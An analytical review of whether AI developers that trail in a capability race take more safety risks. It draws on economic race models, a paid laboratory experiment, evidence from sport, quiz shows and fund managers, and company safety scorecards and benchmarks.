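Enmity matters as much as the gap. In the first example, halving it to 0.25 would double the leader's safety to 0.8. Bova and colleagues propose that developers reduce enmity by promising to give away a large share of any enormous profits, so that losing the race would be less bad. But these numbers don't correspond to values on any real capability index, so nobody can calculate how close a rival has to be before the leader takes less care.

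### When teams know only their own strength

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. With *n* teams, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and a known maximum, a team with capability *x* chooses

*s* = *x* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)

or 1 if that is smaller. For two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1.5. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one with 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weak team probably won't win, so it rarely has to live with the risk it has added. The strong team probably will win, and so has more reason to make its AI safe.

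This is the clearest support in any version of the model for the view that developers who are behind take greater safety risks. But the strongest team still wins every race, and the least careful teams never build anything. A disaster is likely only when every team happens to be weak.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

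| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger is lowest in both columns when teams know nothing about their rank, because they can't react to it. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters far more than skimping on precautions and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make a weak winner less likely.

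AI developers fall between the last two rows, because they can test the models that rivals have released but not unreleased ones.

### Gambling from behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best score always wins, so luck plays no part in the race itself. In other models, players choose how much their results depend on luck, and the player who is behind has a reason to gamble, while the leader does not.

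Suppose a player is two points behind with one round left, and the change in the gap follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The player needs a result two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2 percent of the time. A riskier strategy raises the standard deviation to 3 points but lowers the average result by half a point. The player now needs a result 2.5 points above average, which is only 0.83 standard deviations, and wins 20 percent of the time. For a player two points ahead, the same strategy would reduce the chance of winning from 98 to 69 percent.

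A player who is behind and only wants to win has reason to gamble, because losing by five points is no worse than losing by two. Unlike prospect theory, this explanation doesn't require any special feeling about losses. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a long research race picks a safe technology and the firm behind picks a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) shows the same pattern among patient players once one of them is far enough ahead. It also gives a condition under which both players gamble when the race is close, so one of them soon pulls away.

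A laggard may even prefer a worse strategy because it is different. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, two firms choose between two lines of research. Firms on the same line succeed or fail together, so a laggard that copies the leader can never catch up. The laggard therefore chooses the less promising line more often than the leader does, and on average falls further behind. The less promising line must be only slightly worse, since both firms avoid one that is much worse. The result also depends on there being only two firms. Cabral compares this to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race can shadow the other boat but has a harder choice in a larger fleet.

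A research strategy can have a high risk of failure without being dangerous. For example, a trailing AI developer could bet on an unusual way of training models and still test them thoroughly.

### Is skipping safety work a gamble?

The only benefit of skipping a safety test may be the time it saves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) treats speed as the main benefit. Unsafe developers in its model move faster and spend nothing on safety, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a similar trade-off in a laboratory race.

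The difference affects which developers are tempted to take safety risks. The next table extends the two-point example. "Save time" adds half a point for certain and leaves the standard deviation at 1. The last column adds a 5 percent chance of an accident that puts the player out of the race.

| Position | Chance of winning with full testing | With the gamble | With time saved | With time saved and a 5% risk of ruin |
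|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points behind | 2% | 20% | 7% | 6% |
| Level | 50% | 43% | 69% | 66% |
| Two points ahead | 98% | 69% | 99% | 94% |

If skipping tests only saves time, every player gains something, but tied players gain by far the most, because an extra half point rarely changes the result when the gap is two points. Madsen found a similar pattern among airlines, which had the most accidents when they were close to their profit goal.

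With the risk of ruin included, skipping the tests lowers the leader's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. It still raises the laggard's chance by 4 points, and it raises the chance of a developer level with its rival by 16. So the leader now runs the tests and the laggard skips them, but the level developer has the strongest incentive to skip them. The leader's caution depends on the accident hurting the company that caused it. If outsiders bear nearly all the harm, the "time saved" column is the better guide, and the leader has no reason to run the tests.

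Cimpeanu and colleagues' model shows that developers can have a strong incentive to choose speed over safety even when all are equally capable and none is behind. Each developer follows one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe, and tends to copy whichever earns more. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is close, the developers as a group do better by being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent. But the formulas for the basic model, in which every developer competes with every other, imply that unsafe development still spreads at any risk below 78 percent.

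### The laggard that stops racing

Older economic models of patent races suggest the opposite. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) showed that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) reached the same result for a race with two stages. In these models, a distant laggard spends less on research because extra spending is unlikely to earn a return.

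In some models, the developer that is behind should drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* found that a follower should quit if the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead until the end, so even a tiny head start may settle the race. A follower that could jump ahead competes hard. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) connects this result with the models of gambling, since its follower can either take a risky step or leave. The follower stays in when it is not far behind, hoping that the step will pay off. If the step's outcome is certain, even a small lead again decides the race.

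The evidence that falling behind discourages developers from investing is weak. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers' model that shares their paper's title, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and that the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

A trailing developer may also hold back to learn from the leader's release, which is a better reason than discouragement. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of being first can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait for a rival's release to reveal the dangers. A laggard is well placed to wait if it can see what went wrong for the leader.

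In the patent models, "effort" means research spending, none of which goes to safety. An AI developer that gives up on first place has less reason to rush, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a wider gap also lets the leader be more careful. But a developer that stops competing for the lead may keep selling models, and it could cut its safety staff along with its research budget.

### Rivals that all release something

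Armstrong and colleagues assume that one AI ends the race. In practice, several developers release models, and a careless developer in fourth or fifth place can still do damage, as Epoch's Firefox test of GLM-5.3 suggests.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which every player keeps its own version of the technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player that is stricter than its rivals can loosen its own restrictions and gain power without adding danger. It does so until it matches them. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends only on the player that most wants to win.

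The players in Polborn's model differ in how much they want to win, not in how capable they are. But if falling behind made one developer desperate to win, the leaders would lower their own standard of care to match. A comparison of leaders and laggards would then find no difference in care, even though the laggard had started the decline.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may be unequal. Each firm, including the leader, chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the stronger firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The weaker firm's capability does not add to that risk.

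In one possible outcome, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races at full speed until it draws level with the leader, but creates no danger while it is behind. The leader may slow down or pause to let it catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. If safety research is too far behind, though, the leader keeps racing too.

Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger compares with the profit from speed:

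- Below a hazard of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two level firms cannot keep pacing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, it no longer pays both firms to race regardless of the danger.
- Between the two, either outcome is possible.

Here *g* is the pace of safety research as a share of full speed, *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, which makes the two limits 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between them. The leader starts with a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safe limit, and the follower starts with 0.10. The leader is willing to slow down if the follower will do the same after catching up. If the follower will keep racing regardless, the leader races at once, because that is worth 0.3448 to it, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down for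 a while.

How careful the leader is depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its new models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

A big enough lead can remove the pressure to take safety risks. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that a government could make an AI race as safe as it liked by subsidising a single developer, which could then win while being careful. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a leader takes every precaution once its lead is larger than the enmity between developers.

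### The number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects risk, rather than how being ahead or behind does. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work). When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe on arrival.

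Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects the AI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings the AI sooner. It can also make the AI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, but makes it more dangerous if the number is above it.

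In Polborn's earlier model, adding players has the opposite effect. The benefit of slightly looser restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players, which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. Two rivals are therefore the most reckless when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The earlier model assumes that restrictions only weaken the technology, while the later one assumes that firms must pay for safety with money they would otherwise spend on speed. The later assumption is closer to AI development, where safety teams compete with training runs for staff and chips.

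If the 2026 model is right, new developers entering behind the leader could make every developer less careful, including the leader. Crowding would then lower safety across the industry, and comparing the top developer with the bottom one would not show this decline.

### Which assumptions point to the laggard

Each model's conclusion follows from its assumptions, so counting the models on each side doesn't settle the question. But their predictions differ in ways that evidence could test. If cutting corners is a gamble, a developer should become less careful as it falls further behind. If it mainly saves time, developers that are nearly level should be the least careful, and the leader should become less careful when a rival gets close.

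| Assumption | Who takes less care | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know each other's strength, and only the winner's AI matters | Both, more so as the gap closes; the laggard is the less careful | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Teams know only their own strength | The laggard | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Cutting corners is a gamble | The laggard; sometimes both in a close race | Cabral; Cabral and Anderson |
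| Cutting corners only saves time | Both, most of all when level | The two-point example |
| Cutting corners saves time but may ruin the firm | The laggard, and even more so a firm that is level | The two-point example |
| A distant follower can't catch up | Neither is pushed to hurry; the follower slows down or quits | Harris and Vickers |
| The least careful player sets the danger for everyone | Both, equally | Polborn |
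| Danger depends on the strongest model, and firms can slow down | The laggard races; the leader may hold back | Fudenberg and Koh |
| More firms share the same resources | All of them | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |

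## Do people cut safety when they fall behind in an experimental race?

Race models rely on assumptions about how people respond to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han instead paid volunteers to take part in a simple AI race and recorded what they did. Their data are much less clear than the title of their July 2026 paper, which says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development.

### How the race worked

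Each volunteer played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. The table shows a player's earnings in units worth 2 pence each.

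| Player's choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100 units (£2), and players who tied got 50 each.

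A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

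Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some failed a test of the rules, and many more ran out of time. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected each player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

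Contrary to both predictions, players in each group chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10 percent group, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that players did respond to risk when the difference was large enough. But the groups played at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other differences between players, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

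The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after the registered tests had failed. Researchers who can choose among many analyses are more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance, so the result needs to be replicated with new players.

### Did players who were behind choose Unsafe more often?

The exploratory analysis estimates how a player's circumstances change the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe). A coefficient of *b* multiplies those odds by e^*b*.

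The rival's last move had the clearest influence on players' choices. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time.

The coefficient for being one step ahead was −0.296, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.74 and would lower an even chance to about 43 percent. This is the main evidence for the paper's title, but it applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it is only just significant (p = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05). When the analysis leaves out what players chose in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

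If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficient rises by 0.466 to +0.170, so players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Adding the coefficients in the same way gives the effect of a lead in all four situations.

| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
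| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

The last three rows are rough because they add up several uncertain estimates. But the 0.466 is statistically significant (p = 0.011), so the effect of a lead seems to depend on what the player has just done.

Two rows have positive coefficients, but every row would be negative if falling behind generally made people less careful. Those two rows probably cover more than half of the choices, since players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran simpler versions with a single coefficient for position in all situations. Those coefficients were +0.106 and +0.065, neither significant at the 5 percent level. On average, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe, and may have been slightly less likely.

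The paper's title therefore describes only one of the four situations. A title about players copying their rivals would have fitted the results better, though some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that were more inclined than others to choose Unsafe from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han used the type of analysis they had registered, which allows for such differences between pairs, the coefficient for the rival's last move fell from 0.607 to 0.282 and was just short of statistical significance.

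The researchers also built a model in which people tend to adopt whichever of four strategies earns the most. Two of the strategies copy the rival's last move, and none responds directly to who is ahead. The model roughly reproduces how often each group chose Unsafe, but this is not evidence that falling behind matters.

### How players got ahead

A player could get ahead in this race, or win it outright, only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Each extra Unsafe choice was worth half a step, so a player one step ahead had chosen Unsafe exactly two more times.

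Many of the players in front are people who like choosing Unsafe, which makes it hard to tell what being ahead does to people. Even if a lead made everyone a little more careful, those players might still choose Unsafe more often than the cautious players behind them. The analysis tries to allow for this by including each player's first choice, but one choice is a crude measure of someone's habits. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates don't show what causes what.

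A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start of a step or two. Any later difference between leaders and followers would then come from their position. The test would also be closer to real AI development, where a company may trail for reasons unrelated to its caution, such as starting late or having fewer chips.

### Who bore the risk

Losers could not suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose had a good reason to choose Unsafe even if it wouldn't help them catch up. It earned them 1.4 units more in every round, whatever the rival did, and carried no risk if they lost. A trailing AI developer's model, by contrast, can do harm without ever being the best, and the developer may be held responsible.

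In the 90 percent group, a player could expect to earn more by finishing second than by winning. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds, and the other chooses Safe once and Unsafe after that. The second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units for certain. The winner has 118.4 units but a 90 percent chance of losing them, which makes the expected earnings 11.8 units. Some players may have worked this out and stayed behind on purpose.

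A setback also cost a typical winner only a little over £2, and everyone who finished still received a fixed £2 for taking part. Nobody else lost anything, whereas most of the harm from an AI accident could fall on outsiders.

It is unclear whether this makes the experiment overstate or understate the risks AI developers would take. If a stranger had stood to lose the money, players might have chosen Unsafe more often, or they might have felt guilty and chosen it less often. They also played anonymously and alone, whereas an AI company has a reputation to protect, safety staff who can object, and investors who may want a faster release.

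### Weightlifters

Professional contests offer evidence from people with much more to gain. Contestants who take risks make only their own results less certain, so the contests show who is willing to gamble but not whether they would also endanger others.

*Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters get three attempts at each of two kinds of lift and must announce the weight before each attempt. Their score is the sum of their heaviest successful lift of each kind. Attempting a heavier weight is riskier because the lift is more likely to fail, but it adds more to the score if it succeeds.

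Genakos and Pagliero could compare each lifter at different moments of the same competition because places change quickly. A typical lifter's best and worst places within a competition were about six apart. The comparison removes lasting differences between people in strength and temperament, which the AI race experiment could not do.

Lifters took the least risk in first place. The weight they chose rose steadily from first place to sixth, then fell, and from about 17th place it was no different from first. In sixth place they chose at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler method gives a difference of less than 1 kg. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so even the larger estimate means only about 2 percentage points more risk of failure.

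The differences between neighbouring places were largest between first and second and between third and fourth, which is one place short of a medal. Lifters also responded to their distance from rivals. They chose 1.2 kg more when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when it was the other way round.

These findings suggest that people gamble when they have a realistic chance of gaining from it. If so, the AI developers most tempted to take risks would be those just short of their goal, as in Madsen's airline study, rather than those furthest behind.

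Genakos and Pagliero also found that lifters did worse under the pressure of ranking near the top. At the same weight, they were at least 10 percent more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. A leader can therefore fail more often without choosing to take more risk.

### Quiz champions

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it was the leaders who gambled too much. Elizabeth Boyle and Zur Shapira studied the show's Tournament of Champions in *The Liability of Leading* (2012) to test Shapira and James March's idea that people focus on either a goal or the point of failure.

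Three players compete in each game. Before the final question, each player bets any part of the money they have won so far. In the first round of the tournament, the winners and the four highest-scoring losers go through to the semi-finals, so a leader with plenty of money doesn't need to win to advance.

HuffPost (2011) reports figures from 55 games in 11 tournaments between 1990 and 2001. A player who finished with $8,000 had an 80 percent chance of advancing even without winning, and one with $9,300 was almost certain to advance. Although the players knew this, more than half of the leaders bet enough to try to secure first place, and 56 percent of those who did were knocked out. Of the leaders who already had $9,300 or more, 43 percent bet some of it, which could only harm their chances. Boyle said that leaders took such excessive risks much more often than followers did.

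One game from 2001 shows how this happens. Michelle led with $7,800, and Ryan was second with $7,000. She bet $6,201, which would have brought her to $14,001 if she was right, one dollar more than Ryan could reach by betting everything. He bet only $1,000, enough to reach the $8,000 mark. Both answered wrongly, and Ryan won with $6,000 to her $1,599. If she had bet $200 to reach the same mark, she would have won.

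Boyle and Shapira concluded that leaders concentrate on staying first, while followers switch between trying to win and trying to survive. Mistakes may also explain some players' bets. In *The Perils of Betting to Win*, Boyle and Shapira (2006) had found that very few players in the tournament chose the best bet, although the players were among the best and most experienced on the show.

The quiz result differs from the weightlifting result partly because the contests have different rules. A lifter who is ahead can protect first place by choosing a lighter weight, but a quiz leader who bets little can be overtaken by a rival who bets everything. An AI developer with a narrow lead is more like the quiz leader, because its rivals will keep releasing models whether or not it slows down.

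### Fund managers

Investors put most of their new money into the mutual funds with the best results each year, so a fund that is behind in June has a reason to take more risk for the rest of the year. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested this with 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility (how much their returns swing) by more than funds that were ahead did.

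Later researchers have disagreed about whether the effect is real. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that it disappeared when he measured volatility from daily returns, and attributed the earlier result to errors in estimates from monthly returns. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that ranking funds by their returns in the first half of the year also tends to sort them by how much risk they were taking. Because unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal, the risk of winners and losers can change even if no manager reacts to being ahead or behind. After correcting for this, Schwarz found that losing managers did take more risk.

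*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) used daily data from 1999 to 2022. It found that, relative to funds in the middle, funds in the top fifth at mid-year cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points and funds at the bottom cut theirs by 0.34 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers at the bottom may be afraid of being fired.

They also suggest that losing funds may look riskier than winning ones because the winners have become more careful, even if the losers have not changed. AI companies could be misjudged in the same way. If the leader added safety tests and the others changed nothing, the laggards would look worse by comparison, even though falling behind had not made them less careful.

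In Chen and colleagues' model, when two funds compete, the leader always plays safe near the end of the year, however small its lead. With three or more, it plays safe only if its lead is large enough, because one of several rivals may get lucky. Their data fit this, since the funds with the biggest leads cut their risk the most. The AI race experiment had only two players in each race, so it may exaggerate how careful a leader would be in a larger field. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index in October 2026, so neither had much of a lead to protect.

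## Do lagging AI developers score worse on safety measures?

AI companies rank in nearly the same order on capability as on the AI Safety Index, which put Anthropic first and Mistral last in July 2026. But many of the index's grades depend on what companies publish. When outsiders test the models directly, the gap between leaders and laggards is smaller and less consistent.

### Nine companies, 37 indicators

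The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They used fixed standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

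| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
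| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, and "existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling much stronger AI. "Current harms" combines test results with incidents, privacy and military use. The three leaders outscored every trailing company in all six domains, but in current harms, safety frameworks and governance, the lowest-scoring leader was only a third of a grade ahead of the highest-scoring trailing company.

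Two trailing American companies have moved in opposite directions since the previous edition, in December 2025. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The experts credited Meta with more testing and a fuller account of the risks it plans for, but found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Being behind can't explain both moves. Changes in the index may account for part of them, since the new edition added indicators on incidents and military use and, for the first time, xAI didn't return the questionnaire.

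### Does the ranking follow capability?

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Six of the nine companies have a score on the October 2026 Intelligence Index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta come in the same order on capability and safety, followed by Z.ai and DeepSeek, which tie on capability. The correlation is 0.99. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, it has to reach about 0.89 with six companies, or about 0.7 with nine.

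The other three companies, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, all ranked below Google in October. If Mistral was the weakest of the nine, the correlation for all nine is between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on where xAI and Alibaba rank, which easily passes the test. Whether Google counts as a leader doesn't matter much, because Google scored below Anthropic and OpenAI and above everyone else.

The capability scores are four months newer than the safety evidence, though, and xAI's position changed a lot in 2026. If xAI had been in second place, close to where it stood in August, the correlation would have been about 0.7, right at the limit. The result deserves some caution because one company's position can change it this much.

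The three leaders also account for most of the correlation. Among the six trailing companies alone, it is between 0.41 and 0.81, which is too low to be statistically significant with so few companies. So the index separates the leaders from everyone else, but it doesn't show that a developer a year behind is less careful than one a few months behind.

### Test reports

When a developer releases a model, it may publish a report, often called a system card or model card, on the dangers it tested for. The leaders' reports are detailed. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on laboratory problems with those of people with doctorates. Meta also published a long report, in which it concluded that its Muse Spark model needed safeguards against chemical and biological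 misuse before release.

The trailing companies published much less. xAI gave test scores for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level. Z.ai gave no details of tests for biological or chemical dangers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not mention any such tests.

A missing safety report is evidence of less care, because writing one takes work and lets outsiders check the tests. But a company can test a model without publishing the results. Chinese law requires developers to assess a model's security before release and to file information with regulators, and foreigners see little of that work. These assessments probably don't cover the extreme risks in the leading developers' reports, however, since the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses those risks.

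The tests in a report also may not cover the version people use. Google, for example, changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, although it described the changes.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three leaders in the index have one, as do two of the other six companies, Meta and xAI. That again favours the leaders, but the pattern is weaker across a wider list of companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with published frameworks. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, there are nine others, including Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Magic, an American start-up.

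METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the policies for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for stopping a release. The table shows how many of the nine each company's policy contains.

| Company | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
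| Naver, NVIDIA | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

Three companies outside the leading group match the leaders in their written policies, and one of them, G42, is not a well-known model developer. Cohere's count is low partly because its policy focuses on risks in particular uses of its models rather than on catastrophes.

Counting the elements in a safety framework gives a vague promise the same credit as a strict one. The AI Safety Index judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company had clear authority to act on them. It also criticised the leading developers, which have weakened earlier promises to pause, as Meta has. Having a framework is also becoming weaker evidence of voluntary care, because California now requires large developers of frontier models to publish one.

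### Outside testing and safety staff

Outside testers can catch problems that a developer missed or would rather not report. OpenAI did best on this measure. Specialist companies and the US and British governments' AI institutes tested GPT-5.5, and the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with the broadest set of evaluations. But some of the testing that leading developers arrange is not fully independent, because OpenAI and Google offer to pay some of their testers. OpenAI also indicated that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

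This indicator doesn't fully capture outside testing of open-weight models. Researchers need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Z.ai's models therefore get a good deal of outside scrutiny that Z.ai didn't arrange, though usually too late to change the release.

Safety staffing would be a more direct measure of effort, but it is harder to compare. A big company can employ more safety researchers than a start-up and still devote a smaller share of its staff to safety. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might also belong to the safety team at one company and the product team at another. The index mostly gives credit for evidence that a safety team exists, so Z.ai and Alibaba gained a little for theirs. The index can't show whether a team can stop a release.

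### Companies that didn't answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four lowest-scoring companies in the index, didn't. If answering the questionnaire were unrelated to a company's score, the chance that the four lowest scorers would be the four that didn't answer would be 1 in 126.

Not answering the questions could lower a company's score because one indicator gives credit for answering and because the experts had less evidence to assess. Z.ai finished 0.01 points above Alibaba, so its answers alone could explain why it ranked higher. But a careless company might avoid the questions because its answers would look bad, in which case the low grade is fair. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work.

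Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises another possible bias. Several of the experts share serious concerns about advanced AI, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action, so they may prefer companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe. The existential safety and information sharing domains seem most open to these objections. If the two are left out and the remaining letter grades are converted to points, the order barely changes, except that Alibaba overtakes Z.ai.

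The gap shrinks in current harms, the domain that depends least on disclosure. OpenAI beat Z.ai by 1.4 points overall but by only a third of a grade in that domain. For the six companies with capability scores, the correlation between capability and the current-harms grade is 0.85, just short of statistical significance. Another scorecard based on disclosure, such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, wouldn't help much. It measures how open companies are about their models, and a company can be open about poor safety work.

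### How the models behave in tests

Researchers can ask every model the same questions, regardless of what its developer has published. The index includes four such sets of tests, with results for every company except Meta. Higher scores are better in the first three columns, and lower scores are better in the last.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
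| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or companies' own policies. TrustLLM adds truthfulness, privacy and fairness, and the Center for AI Safety's collection includes tests of honesty and resistance to misuse.

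Alibaba came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai on AIR-Bench, although neither company does well in the overall index. Mistral came last on all four benchmarks. Google did no better than xAI on any of them, which is hard to reconcile with their overall scores of 2.01 for Google and 0.65 for xAI. However, two of Google's figures are doubtful. Its recorded score on a HELM test of social bias is zero, perhaps because of a technical fault, and its HELM average leaves that test out. Its AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of the category scores it is based on, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

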